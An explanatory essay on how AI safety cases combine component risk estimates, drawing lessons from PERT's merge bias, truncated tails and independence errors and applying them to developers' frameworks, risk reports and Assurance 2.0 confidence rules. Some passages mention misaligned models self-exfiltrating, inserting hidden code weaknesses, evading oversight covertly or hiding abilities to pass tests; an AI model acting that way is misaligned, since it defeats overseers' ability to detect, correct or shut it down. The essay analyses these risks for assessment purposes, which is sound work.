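# Combining component risk estimates in AI safety cases: merge bias, shared errors and lost tails

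## PERT, its three known errors, and what a safety case is

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Before releasing one, a developer may have to judge whether it could cause a catastrophe, such as a crippling cyberattack or the creation of a biological weapon by someone who could not otherwise have made one. Assessors cannot settle this in a single step, so they split the question up. Some test whether the model can find flaws in software, and others study what it knows about pathogens. Someone then has to combine the answers into a judgement about the whole system. A component estimate is the probability, frequency or size of harm that an assessor assigns to one part. Good component estimates can still produce a bad total if the method of combining them is wrong.

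Project planners faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s. PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is a method for estimating how long a project will take from uncertain estimates of how long its tasks will take. It spread quickly, and its inventors, then other critics, identified its errors. Three of these errors could recur when people combine estimates of AI risk, and each might make a catastrophe look less likely than it is.

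### How PERT works

The US Navy began work on PERT in January 1958 to track Polaris, its programme to build a submarine-launched ballistic missile. The team came from the Navy's Special Projects Office, the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton, and the missile maker Lockheed. The office already held weekly briefings with charts that rated each subsystem as in "good shape" or as having a "minor weakness". The team wrote in the office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) that such labels could hide trouble, because a missed milestone might look trivial within its own subsystem and still delay something important elsewhere. With perhaps 5,000 events to follow, nobody could trace these connections unaided.

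*Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) presented PERT to other researchers. By 1964 there were nearly 1,000 books and articles on the method, according to a history that Laufer (2014) quotes. The history's author also saw considerable evidence that the Navy had deliberately oversold PERT to keep Congress and other critics at a distance.

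A PERT planner starts by drawing a network. Its points are events, such as the moment a motor qualifies for firing, and its arrows are the tasks that lead from one event to the next. An event happens only when every task leading into it is complete.

The engineers responsible for each task then estimate three durations: optimistic (a), most likely (m) and pessimistic (b). The Navy team described the pessimistic figure as a time that perhaps one in a hundred similar tasks would need. Engineers were meant to exclude "acts of God" from it, which included wrecks, unusual strikes and the failure of any research project that all the experts had expected to succeed.

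Two formulas turn the three durations into an average and a measure of spread:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

For a task with estimates of 4, 6 and 14 weeks, the mean is 7 weeks and the standard deviation about 1.7. The mean is later than the most likely time because the longest estimate is further from it than the shortest. The formulas are based on a beta distribution, a curve confined to the range between a and b, with its peak at m. The team set the standard deviation at one-sixth of the range, found that the mean then followed a nearly straight-line rule, and adopted that rule. The rule moves the estimate one-third of the way from the most likely time towards the midpoint of the range. The team had no data to support the choice of one-third, and planned to leave the fraction adjustable in the computer program.

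Next the planner adds up the means along each chain of tasks. Where chains meet, the longest one sets the date. In the Navy's worked example, one event had to wait for two chains, expected to finish in weeks 58 and 85. The planner dated the event week 85 and dropped the shorter chain from the calculation. The longest chain through the whole network is the critical path. A delay anywhere along it delays the finish by the same amount, while tasks off the path have slack, meaning they can run somewhat late without moving the expected finish.

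The last step is to estimate the probability of finishing by a given date. The planner adds the squares of the standard deviations of the tasks on the critical path, then takes the square root to get the standard deviation of the finish date, which is assumed to follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The Navy's example project had an expected finish in week 92 with a standard deviation of 6.2 weeks, so the curve gave it about a 5 per cent chance of finishing by its scheduled date, week 82.

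### The three errors

Merge bias is the error of judging a whole by its single worst path when several uncertain paths must all go well. PERT bases a project's finish date on the path that is longest on average, but a different path may turn out to be the late one, so its dates come out too early. The Navy Special Projects Office team acknowledged this in 1958 and guessed that the error might be a couple of months.

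PERT also gives each task a bounded distribution, a beta curve that ends at the pessimistic estimate. The curve assigns no probability to anything worse, which cuts off the tail, the part of a distribution that holds rare, extreme values.

The remaining error is to treat the uncertainties as independent. Adding the tasks' variances is correct only if their delays are unrelated, but a shortage of one component or one engineer's habitual optimism can make many tasks overrun at once. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in the notes to their scheduling textbook (*Research Notes for Chapter 16*), complain that the literature "simply glossed over" this problem for decades.

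MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) tried to measure the size and direction of these errors in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*. According to the summary in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017), replacing the beta distribution with a triangular one changed almost nothing, but merge bias was serious unless one path was clearly longer than the rest. This ranking of errors may not hold for AI, because schedulers mostly want the average finish date, while assessors of catastrophic risk want to know about outcomes far out in the tail, where the shape of the distribution could matter a great deal.

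### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety frameworks.

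The building block is the claim, a statement that is either true or false. A claim at the top says that the system is safe enough, and subclaims support it, each resting on further subclaims or directly on evidence. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew up an example for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims sit below:

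- The system would not give attackers "uplift" in conventional cyberattacks, meaning that it would not make them noticeably more capable, even with no safeguards in place.
- The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any already known.

Every attack is either conventional or novel, so the two subclaims leave no gap between them. If both are true, the top claim follows.

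To support the subclaim about conventional attacks, a developer lists the ways an attack could happen. Each is a pathway, a route by which an AI system could lead to catastrophic harm. Goemans and colleagues call each pathway a "risk model" and define it by an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person with no technical training uses the system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then tests the system on similar exercises, in which the solver must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden string of characters. If the system cannot raise the untrained person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer rules out that pathway.

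No one can list the pathways for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the template requires different evidence, namely that the developer monitors how people use the system, will revise the safety case if something new turns up, and can take the system offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues object that the template goes straight from this subclaim to evidence without an argument connecting them. They have a point, because a good emergency plan limits the damage from a novel attack but does not show that there is no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues themselves list two weaknesses: harm could spread faster than the developer can react, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

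The template dates from 2024, when developers relied largely on showing that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Models have since become far more capable, and a developer today might struggle to support the subclaim about conventional attacks, but the structure of the argument is the same either way.

The word "unacceptable" in the top claim refers to a risk tolerance, the level of risk above which a developer or regulator says a system should not be deployed. Goemans and colleagues described the level in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI, and a number would have implied more rigour than the evidence allowed. They also took the level as given, since setting it means weighing the system's benefits as well as its dangers.

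### Confidence and the probability of harm

A safety case can contain two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is confidence, the probability an assessor gives to a claim being true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases, uses doubt in its calculations, which is one minus confidence. The other is the probability of harm per year, which concerns the system and the world it operates in.

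*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between confidence in a claim and a probability stated in the claim. Suppose a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty. It is then reasonable to be 95 per cent confident in this one. The 95 per cent describes how far to trust the forecast, and one could equally be 95 per cent confident in a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of sun.

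Suppose a developer claims that its system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in the claim. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the claim is false, not the chance of a catastrophe. If the claim is false, the yearly probability might be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5, and the assessor can't tell which from the confidence figure. Either number can also change without the other. More testing might raise confidence to 99 per cent without making the system any safer. Running the system for ten years instead of one raises the total chance of a catastrophe but doesn't change confidence in the yearly figure.

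Safety engineers sometimes make several such claims about one system. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) describes an engineer who claims an accident probability of one in ten million, and also claims one in ten thousand in case the first claim is wrong. The weaker claim is easier to believe. It would be unnecessary if anyone were certain of the stronger one, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right to.

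AI developers face a similar choice. Barrett and colleagues note that developers can claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, in which case confidence in the claim may be low, or they can claim only that harm above a stated size has at most a stated probability, in which case confidence may be higher. The cyber template uses binary claims rather than numerical ones, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they treat a substantiated claim as 100 per cent true. A developer who attached a confidence figure would still need to know how much confidence was enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish the confidence that a decision requires from the confidence that an argument provides.

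### From schedules to safety arguments

PERT's troubles are relevant to AI because a system is safe only if every pathway to harm is closed, just as a project is on time only if every path through its network is on time. In *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, two lines of testing each have a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time, and the milestone that waits for both has only a 36 per cent chance. Real projects can face much worse odds. The guidance describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it, in a programme whose managers had identified only one risk.

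In an AI assessment, the deadline corresponds to the risk tolerance and the task durations to the component estimates. Judging a project by its critical path is like judging a system by its most worrying pathway. Goemans and colleagues saw the danger of overlooking the combined risk. A full safety case would cover cyber risk alongside others, such as biological weapons and loss of control over the system, and would need a separate claim that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. They expect developers to turn to outside assessors to support that claim. When they illustrate how to break down cyber risk itself, they simply assume that the sum is acceptable. There is little guidance on combining risks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear even whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to judge a whole model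 unacceptable.

The correspondence depends on reading the subclaims as joined by "and". That reading is clear in the cyber case, but not in every safety case. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) criticises a common notation for safety cases because it leaves the logical reading to expert judgement. The correspondence also applies only to whole pathways, not to the steps within them. Durations add up along a path of a schedule, whereas every step of a pathway to harm has to succeed, so blocking one step is enough to block the pathway. For example, an attacker must both find a flaw and exploit it, so the cyber template counts a system as safe on that pathway if it fails the tests for either step.

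More fundamentally, delay is a matter of degree, and managers can often make up two lost weeks elsewhere in a project. Catastrophic harm is harder to offset in this way, and extra margin against cyberattacks does nothing to stop a pathogen. Safety engineers do still sometimes trade one risk for another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which they may accept one risk in return for an equal or larger reduction in another. This principle is easier to defend for accidents that a society can absorb than for one from which it could not recover.

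An adversary may choose the pathway to harm, whereas delays in a schedule are not deliberate. The adversary will look for the pathway with the weakest defences and move to another if a developer closes it, so the pathways' probabilities depend on one another and on what the developer does. The Navy Special Projects Office team briefly considered a situation closer to the attacker's, in which several groups work on alternatives and everyone stops once one of them succeeds. The planner then needs the shortest time instead of the longest. Goemans and colleagues deal with the attacker's freedom to choose by testing the easiest pathways, reasoning that a system that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. That works if the system finds the same things hard that people do, which is not guaranteed.

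The other great advantage of schedules is that planners can check them within months. By contrast, someone who puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and still probably see no sign of the error for thirty years. The Navy team intended to compare its engineers' estimates with the actual times and adjust the formula, but planners did not make full use of this advantage. When practitioners worried that the engineers' estimates would be biased, Malcolm and colleagues recommended a calibration programme, but Baker and Trietsch know of nobody who carried it out. PERT's defenders instead pointed to the success of Polaris, though the critic Grubbs had warned in 1962 that one successful project did not prove the method sound.

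## How AI developers and risk modellers combine their estimates today

Critics could find PERT's errors because the Navy team had published its formulas. Reports on AI risk seldom give a formula for total risk, but any report that draws one verdict from several findings follows some rule, and a careful reader can often work it out.

### How to find the rule

In computed aggregation, a stated formula turns the component estimates into a total, so two people with the same inputs get the same answer. In judged aggregation, someone judges the overall risk from the component estimates. Many assessments mix the two, for example by judging each part separately and then applying a fixed rule to the results.

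If a document doesn't state its rule for combining risk estimates, a reader can check whether different inputs would change the verdict. For example, a system might have four areas of risk, each comfortably within its limit. If the system would fail when one area exceeded its limit, a single bad area is enough. If it would still pass with all four areas just below their limits, the assessor isn't adding the areas together and is in effect judging by the worst one. Sometimes the text doesn't settle what would happen, so the verdict depends on somebody's judgement, and it is useful to find out who makes it.

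How estimates can be combined also depends on their units. An assessor can add or multiply probabilities and dollars, but can't do arithmetic with grades such as "low" unless each grade has a defined probability range.

### Separate limits for each domain

The rule for combining estimates in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is easy to infer. Version 3.1, published in April, covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research together with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each domain has at least one "critical capability level", the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Two domains also have a lower "tracked" level, for significant but not severe harm.

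The company tests a new model against these levels. If the model reaches none of them, the company considers its risk acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. If the model reaches a level, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk enough before releasing it. For a critical level, it must also write a safety case. The framework requires only the safeguards that make the risk acceptable "relative just to the specific" level. The procedure does not add up the remaining risk across domains.

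Suppose each domain had a numerical risk, r, and a limit, t. A model would pass if

r₁ ≤ t₁ and r₂ ≤ t₂ and r₃ ≤ t₃ and r₄ ≤ t₄

which is the same as

max(r₁/t₁, r₂/t₂, r₃/t₃, r₄/t₄) ≤ 1

Only the largest of the four ratios affects the result. PERT treats merging chains of tasks in the same way.

Under this rule, the riskier of two models can pass while the safer one fails. Suppose the limit in every domain is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year. A model with a risk of 0.9 in 1,000 in each of the four domains passes, with a total of about 3.6 in 1,000. Another model, with a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 from cyberattacks and almost none elsewhere, fails, although its total is less than a third as large. A developer could keep the total down by setting the separate limits low enough that their sum was tolerable. Google DeepMind's limits describe abilities and have no probabilities attached,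 so an outsider can't check whether the total risk they allow is tolerable.

The rule was easier to defend when models were weak. If a model below a capability level can't help anyone build a weapon, its risk in that domain is close to zero, and four such risks add up to very little. Once a model reaches several levels, each domain carries some remaining risk that the company has accepted separately, and those risks add up.

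Risk in one domain can also increase risk in another. Google DeepMind describes machine-learning research ability as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor for several pathways", because a model that speeds up AI research could hasten other dangers. Separate verdicts on the four domains omit this effect unless the assessors of one domain happen to include it in theirs.

Individual companies' assessments also leave out the combined risk from all companies' models. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. Ten companies could each reason this way and be right that their own release adds little, even if the combined risk from all ten is high.

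OpenAI also works category by category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. In May 2026 the company published a second document to relate its practices to new laws in California and Europe, but wrote that the earlier framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity while testing Astra, then an upcoming model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber. A reassuring result in biology would not have changed that conclusion. A rule that treats each category separately works well as an alarm, because one bad result sets it off at once. However,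 it would not detect a general rise in risk that stayed below every threshold.

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, not that the model had them. It had lost confidence that the model was below the critical level, which is enough to trigger action but doesn't give a probability of harm.

### Several "low" verdicts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does require an overall assessment. Version 3.4, in force since July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The policy lists four threats:

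- People with basic scientific training use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- Well-resourced teams use it to develop new ones.
- Misaligned AI systems sabotage the organisations that rely on them, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely.
- AI automates research so thoroughly that dangerous technologies, including AI itself, advance too fast to manage.

For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards, then provide "an overall risk assessment" and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy contains no rule for combining the four analyses into the overall assessment, so this is left to judgement. Internal experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies'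 models would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

People can consider factors that taking the maximum leaves out. For instance, Anthropic recognises that automated AI research could make all the other threats "develop very quickly", so an executive could treat a "low" grade for research as more worrying. But a reader can't tell from the grades alone whether anyone made such an adjustment.

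Anthropic published the second report under the policy, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four threats moved up a grade, but neither went above "low". Misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The grade for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, after Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Automated research was rated "low", though the blogger thought Anthropic held this view with less conviction because models had become too capable for its best tests.

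Verbal ratings can't show whether the overall risk gets worse enough to matter when two threats out of four get worse. Suppose "low" meant a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Four threats all rated "low" would total about 4 in 1,000 if each were at the bottom of that range, which is still "low", but about 4 in 100 if each were at the top, which is well above it.

The misalignment chapter of the August report comes closer to a calculation. It treats the expected harm from misalignment as a sum. One part is harm that arises without anyone intending it and follows one of eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or inserting hidden weaknesses into code. Other parts are harm by routes not on the list and harm from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered. Anthropic divides the harm on the eight pathways again, according to whether the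 misalignment is already known, unknown and present throughout the model's behaviour, or unknown and limited to certain contexts. For each type, the reasoning has roughly this form:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

Anthropic then rates the formula's factors in words. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". In the chapter's eight main claims, Anthropic doesn't rate the harm that pervasive misalignment would do if it existed and safeguards failed, so one of the three factors has no rating. Nobody could multiply these terms, and the chapter's final verdict of "low" is a judgement. The verdict appears under the heading "Overall assessment of risk", but it covers only misalignment, not the four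 threats together.

Even without numbers, a critic can use the formula to decide which claims to check. The chapter's first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without being noticed. Much of the other evidence is that Anthropic looked for bad behaviour and didn't find it, which is reassuring only if the models can't hide it. An error in the first claim would therefore raise several terms of the sum at once.

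In September, Anthropic explained in its summary of tests on two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, why it had raised its risk grade from "very low" to "low". The change reflected "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Raising the grade was sensible, since doubt about a reassuring estimate is a reason to expect more risk. But the grade now combines the probability of harm with the assessor's confidence in that probability, and a reader can't separate the two.

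Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released later in September, contains verdicts of different kinds. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's executive summary treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with new ones. Anthropic also finds the model "far from substituting for" its research staff, with no sign that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and repeats its August verdict that catastrophic risk from misalignment is low. These verdicts are, in turn, a capability class, a comparison with human workers and a grade of risk. Results on cyberattacks appear under a separate heading, outside the tests that the policy requires. The summary contains no combined figure, and it is hard to see how one could be calculated from these verdicts.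 In practice, the decision to release the model served as the overall verdict.

Judged aggregation also makes it harder to tell how a criticism of one estimate affects the overall risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the risk from automated research "very low", and concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating (METR, 2026). The report graded four threats without giving numbers or a formula for combining them, so a reader could not replace the disputed estimate and recalculate the total.

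A total risk estimate also omits any threats the assessors didn't select. Anthropic wrote in the February report that it focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Focusing on the most obvious dangers is a reasonable use of an assessor's time, but the "low" rating then covers only the selected risks.

### Why developers avoid numbers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both explain in their frameworks why their criteria are loose, but neither argues directly against estimating risk in numbers. Anthropic believes that AI is developing too quickly for anyone to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers provide strong arguments instead of fixed test scores. The company accepts that developers may then disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.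 Google DeepMind says that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Goemans and colleagues had a similar worry when they left numbers out of their cyber template.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they don't justify leaving figures out. An assessor who writes "low" is as uncertain as one who writes "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100", but only the second tells the reader how uncertain they are. Still, people tend to quote the middle of a range and forget its ends, and they can trust a published number more than its author intended.

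Developers may have a legal motive too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts discussed how a company without legal protection may prefer not to disclose a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy. The same caution could easily extend to probabilities, although the paper doesn't make that claim. It does argue that regulators can't consistently enforce a limit such as "meaningful uplift" until someone defines it in measurable terms.

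### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories must model and estimate each "systemic" risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of such models. Modelling a risk broadly means tracing how the harm could come about. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modelling methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. One company could plausibly offer a simulation and another a reasoned argument that the risk is "low", and both could claim to have complied.

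California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is more specific about harm. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must assess such risks and publish the results. The definition sets a threshold for harm but not a tolerable probability. On this wording, it may also miss harm spread across many smaller events. A thousand separate cyberattacks costing $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold.

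Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with the Californian definition in separate documents. The probability of global destabilisation can be low while the probability of an attack that kills 60 people is considerably higher. Before comparing or combining grades from different documents, readers need to check that the grades refer to the same event.

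### Models that calculate a total

Some researchers do compute totals. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and governance. They combined the discussion with literature reviews and their own analysis to list unsolved problems, concentrating on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some ways of losing control of AI. They did not build or test a model for the paper, and they report agreement in phrases such as "emerging consensus" without counting votes. Several of them had also helped develop the two methods the paper compares. This is a reason to be cautious about their praise of these methods, but it makes their criticisms more persuasive.

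The first method builds scenarios. A modeller chooses a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack, and breaks the attack into steps. The basic calculation is

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability that every step succeeds × harm per success

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, each attack has four steps, and each step succeeds half the time if the previous one succeeded. One attempt in 16 gets through, which makes 12.5 successful attacks a year. At $2 million each, the expected damage is $25 million. If AI raises the success rate of every step from 50 to 60 per cent, about 13 per cent of attempts get through and the expected damage roughly doubles, to $52 million.

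Risk modellers take starting values from historical records where they can, then ask experts how a given score on a test of AI ability would change each one. Some projects have tried language models in place of human experts. The modellers fit a beta distribution to each set of answers, as PERT did. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from every distribution and recalculates the total. The output is a range for yearly damage instead of a single figure. A companion project has built nine such models of cyberattacks.

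The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Take an attack with two steps, writing malicious software and avoiding detection. Assume there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI system is highly capable. If it is, each step succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and if it isn't, 30 per cent. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the two averages gives 25 per cent for the whole attack. The network works through the cases separately:

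(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.29

The answer is 29 per cent because a system that is good at one step is probably good at the other. Modellers can add defences to the diagram in the same way, and they can calculate the probability that a threat crosses a limit chosen by a government or a company. The tables grow quickly, however. A variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 rows and one with ten needs 1,024, and someone has to estimate each row. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they are poor at modelling attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

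Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which avoids having to estimate the links between them. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption "rarely justified". A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so five inputs have ten and ten inputs have 45. Estimating them all might not help, because the estimates could be as uncertain as the inputs. Jackson and colleagues see this as an argument for small models. That is reasonable in practice, but it does not remove the error caused by assuming independence. When abilities rise together, multiplying the averages understates the chance that a whole attack succeeds.

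Workshop participants were also concerned about what the models omit. A modeller can work through only a few of the possible scenarios, so the total may leave out much of the risk. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods "may essentially function as lower bound estimates". They don't measure how much risk is omitted, and their conclusion depends on the models not overstating the risk from the scenarios they include. For example, a model that covers half the risk but overstates that half tenfold would give a total five times too high.

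If a total really is a lower bound, it can still help a developer choose between safeguards. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more of it than another. A lower bound is much less useful for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, because that requires some assurance that the risk is no higher than a stated level.

Many participants' preferred remedy was to use several models and compare or average their results, as climate scientists do. This helps when the models make different mistakes. But if they all assume independence and leave out the same unfamiliar scenarios, the average will also be too low.

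Calculation and judgement can also be combined. Jackson and colleagues describe the PRA for AI framework, in which assessors follow a set procedure to place risks in bands and collect the bands in a report card. They also suggest that risk models should provide evidence for safety cases. A developer would then have a calculated figure for some pathways, with its assumptions written down, but someone would still have to judge how strongly that figure supports the claim that the system is safe.

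| Document or method | What it combines | Rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Judgements in four domains | Every domain must be acceptable, so the worst one decides | The sum across domains, and effects of one domain on another |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability levels in three categories | One category can trigger action by itself | A general rise below every threshold |
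| Anthropic's policy | Analyses of four threats | Executives judge the whole | A stated way to get from the parts to the total |
| Anthropic's August risk report, misalignment chapter | Likelihood, harm and failure of safeguards, graded in words | A sum of products in outline, with a judged result | Numbers, and the other three threats |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Separate findings on weapons, research and misalignment | None stated in the summary | A combined level of risk |
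| Scenario models | Attempts, success at each step and damage | Multiplication, then simulation | Scenarios nobody chose, and usually links between inputs |
| Bayesian networks | Causes, defences and their effects | Conditional probabilities | Feedback loops, and causes missing from the diagram |

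## Combining confidence in the claims of a safety case

Scenario models and Bayesian networks estimate harm, but a decision-maker reading a safety case wants to know how much confidence to place in its top claim, given the doubt about each claim that supports it. Safety engineers have several rules for calculating that confidence. For the same three subclaims, the rules give answers ranging from 55 to 99.7 per cent, so the choice of rule can matter more than the estimates themselves.

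### How Assurance 2.0 works

Several of these rules belong to Assurance 2.0, in which a case receives a probability only after passing the checks described in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Assessors first check the argument's logic. The top claim must be true if everything beneath it is true, and assessors must have good reason to believe everything beneath it. An argument whose subclaims merely suggest the conclusion fails this check, because the gap could hide a safety flaw. Assessors also look for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to think a claim might be false, and the developer must refute each one or change the case. Any remaining doubts must carry little risk.

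Each step in the argument can also have a sideclaim, which is a condition the step depends on. If a developer argues that a system is safe because it copes with every hazard on a list, the sideclaim is that the list is complete. Whatever rule assessors use to combine their confidence in the subclaims, they multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim.

The calculation starts at the bottom of the case, with the probability that a claim is true given the evidence for it. This probability can be high because the evidence is good, or because the assessor already believed the claim. To tell which, assessors can compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if it were false. In an example with invented numbers from Bloomfield and Rushby, correct software passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time and incorrect software passes 33 per cent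 of the time. A pass is therefore about three times as likely from correct software, but it raises confidence in the software only from about 98.5 to 99.5 per cent, so nearly all of the final confidence preceded the test.

The same comparison matters for tests of dangerous abilities in AI. If a model that hides its abilities would pass almost as often as a harmless one, a pass provides almost no evidence about which of the two was tested.

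### When every claim must be true

Take a parent claim that is true only if all of its subclaims are true. The chain rule of probability gives the exact answer:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Assessors can use this conditional chain when claims build on each other, for example when one claim is that a developer will detect an attack and the next is that the developer will respond after detecting it.

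If the claims are independent, learning that one is true makes no difference to the others. The chain then reduces to the product of the separate confidences:

confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Often nobody knows how the claims depend on one another. Assessors can then add up the doubts, where each doubt d is 1 − c:

doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

This sum of doubts gives the lowest possible confidence in the parent claim, known as the Fréchet lower bound. The bound is exact when no two of the claims can be false together. It holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions. If the doubts add up to more than 100 per cent, the bound is zero.

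Confidence in the parent claim also has a Fréchet upper bound, which is the lowest confidence among the subclaims, because the subclaims can't all be true more often than the least certain of them is true.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare their rules on three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The sum of doubts gives 0.55 and the product gives 0.612. The chain gives 0.761 if the second claim has a probability of 0.89 given the first, and the third has a probability of 0.95 given the first two. The upper bound is 0.80. The chain exceeds the product here because the claims tend to be true together. That is probably common in practice, since several claims often depend on the same team and the same tests. So when all the claims must be true, assuming independence tends to make assessors too cautious.

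### A cyber safety case with numbers filled in

Barrett and colleagues tried the product and the sum of doubts on part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. The parent claim is that the developer will need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
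- The developer takes the system offline within one day of finding that the top claim no longer holds.

For illustration, they assumed 60, 90 and 80 per cent confidence in these subclaims given the evidence, and 80, 90 and 70 per cent in the matching sideclaims. Multiplying each pair gives 48, 81 and 56 per cent, and the product of those three figures is 21.8 per cent. The doubts are 52, 19 and 44 per cent, which add up to 115, so the sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero, which is correct but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

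Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards to find how good the inputs would have to be. This part of the case has seven components, made up of three judgements about evidence and four sideclaims. For 95 per cent confidence overall, with the same confidence p in each component, the two rules require

product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27 per cent

sum of doubts: 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29 per cent

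Either way, each component needs about 99.3 per cent confidence, because a total doubt of 5 per cent divided among seven components leaves about 0.7 per cent for each. A full safety case might easily have a hundred components, and each would then need about 99.95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues expected even 99.3 per cent to be extremely hard to reach, because the claims concern how people and organisations will behave as well as what a model can do.

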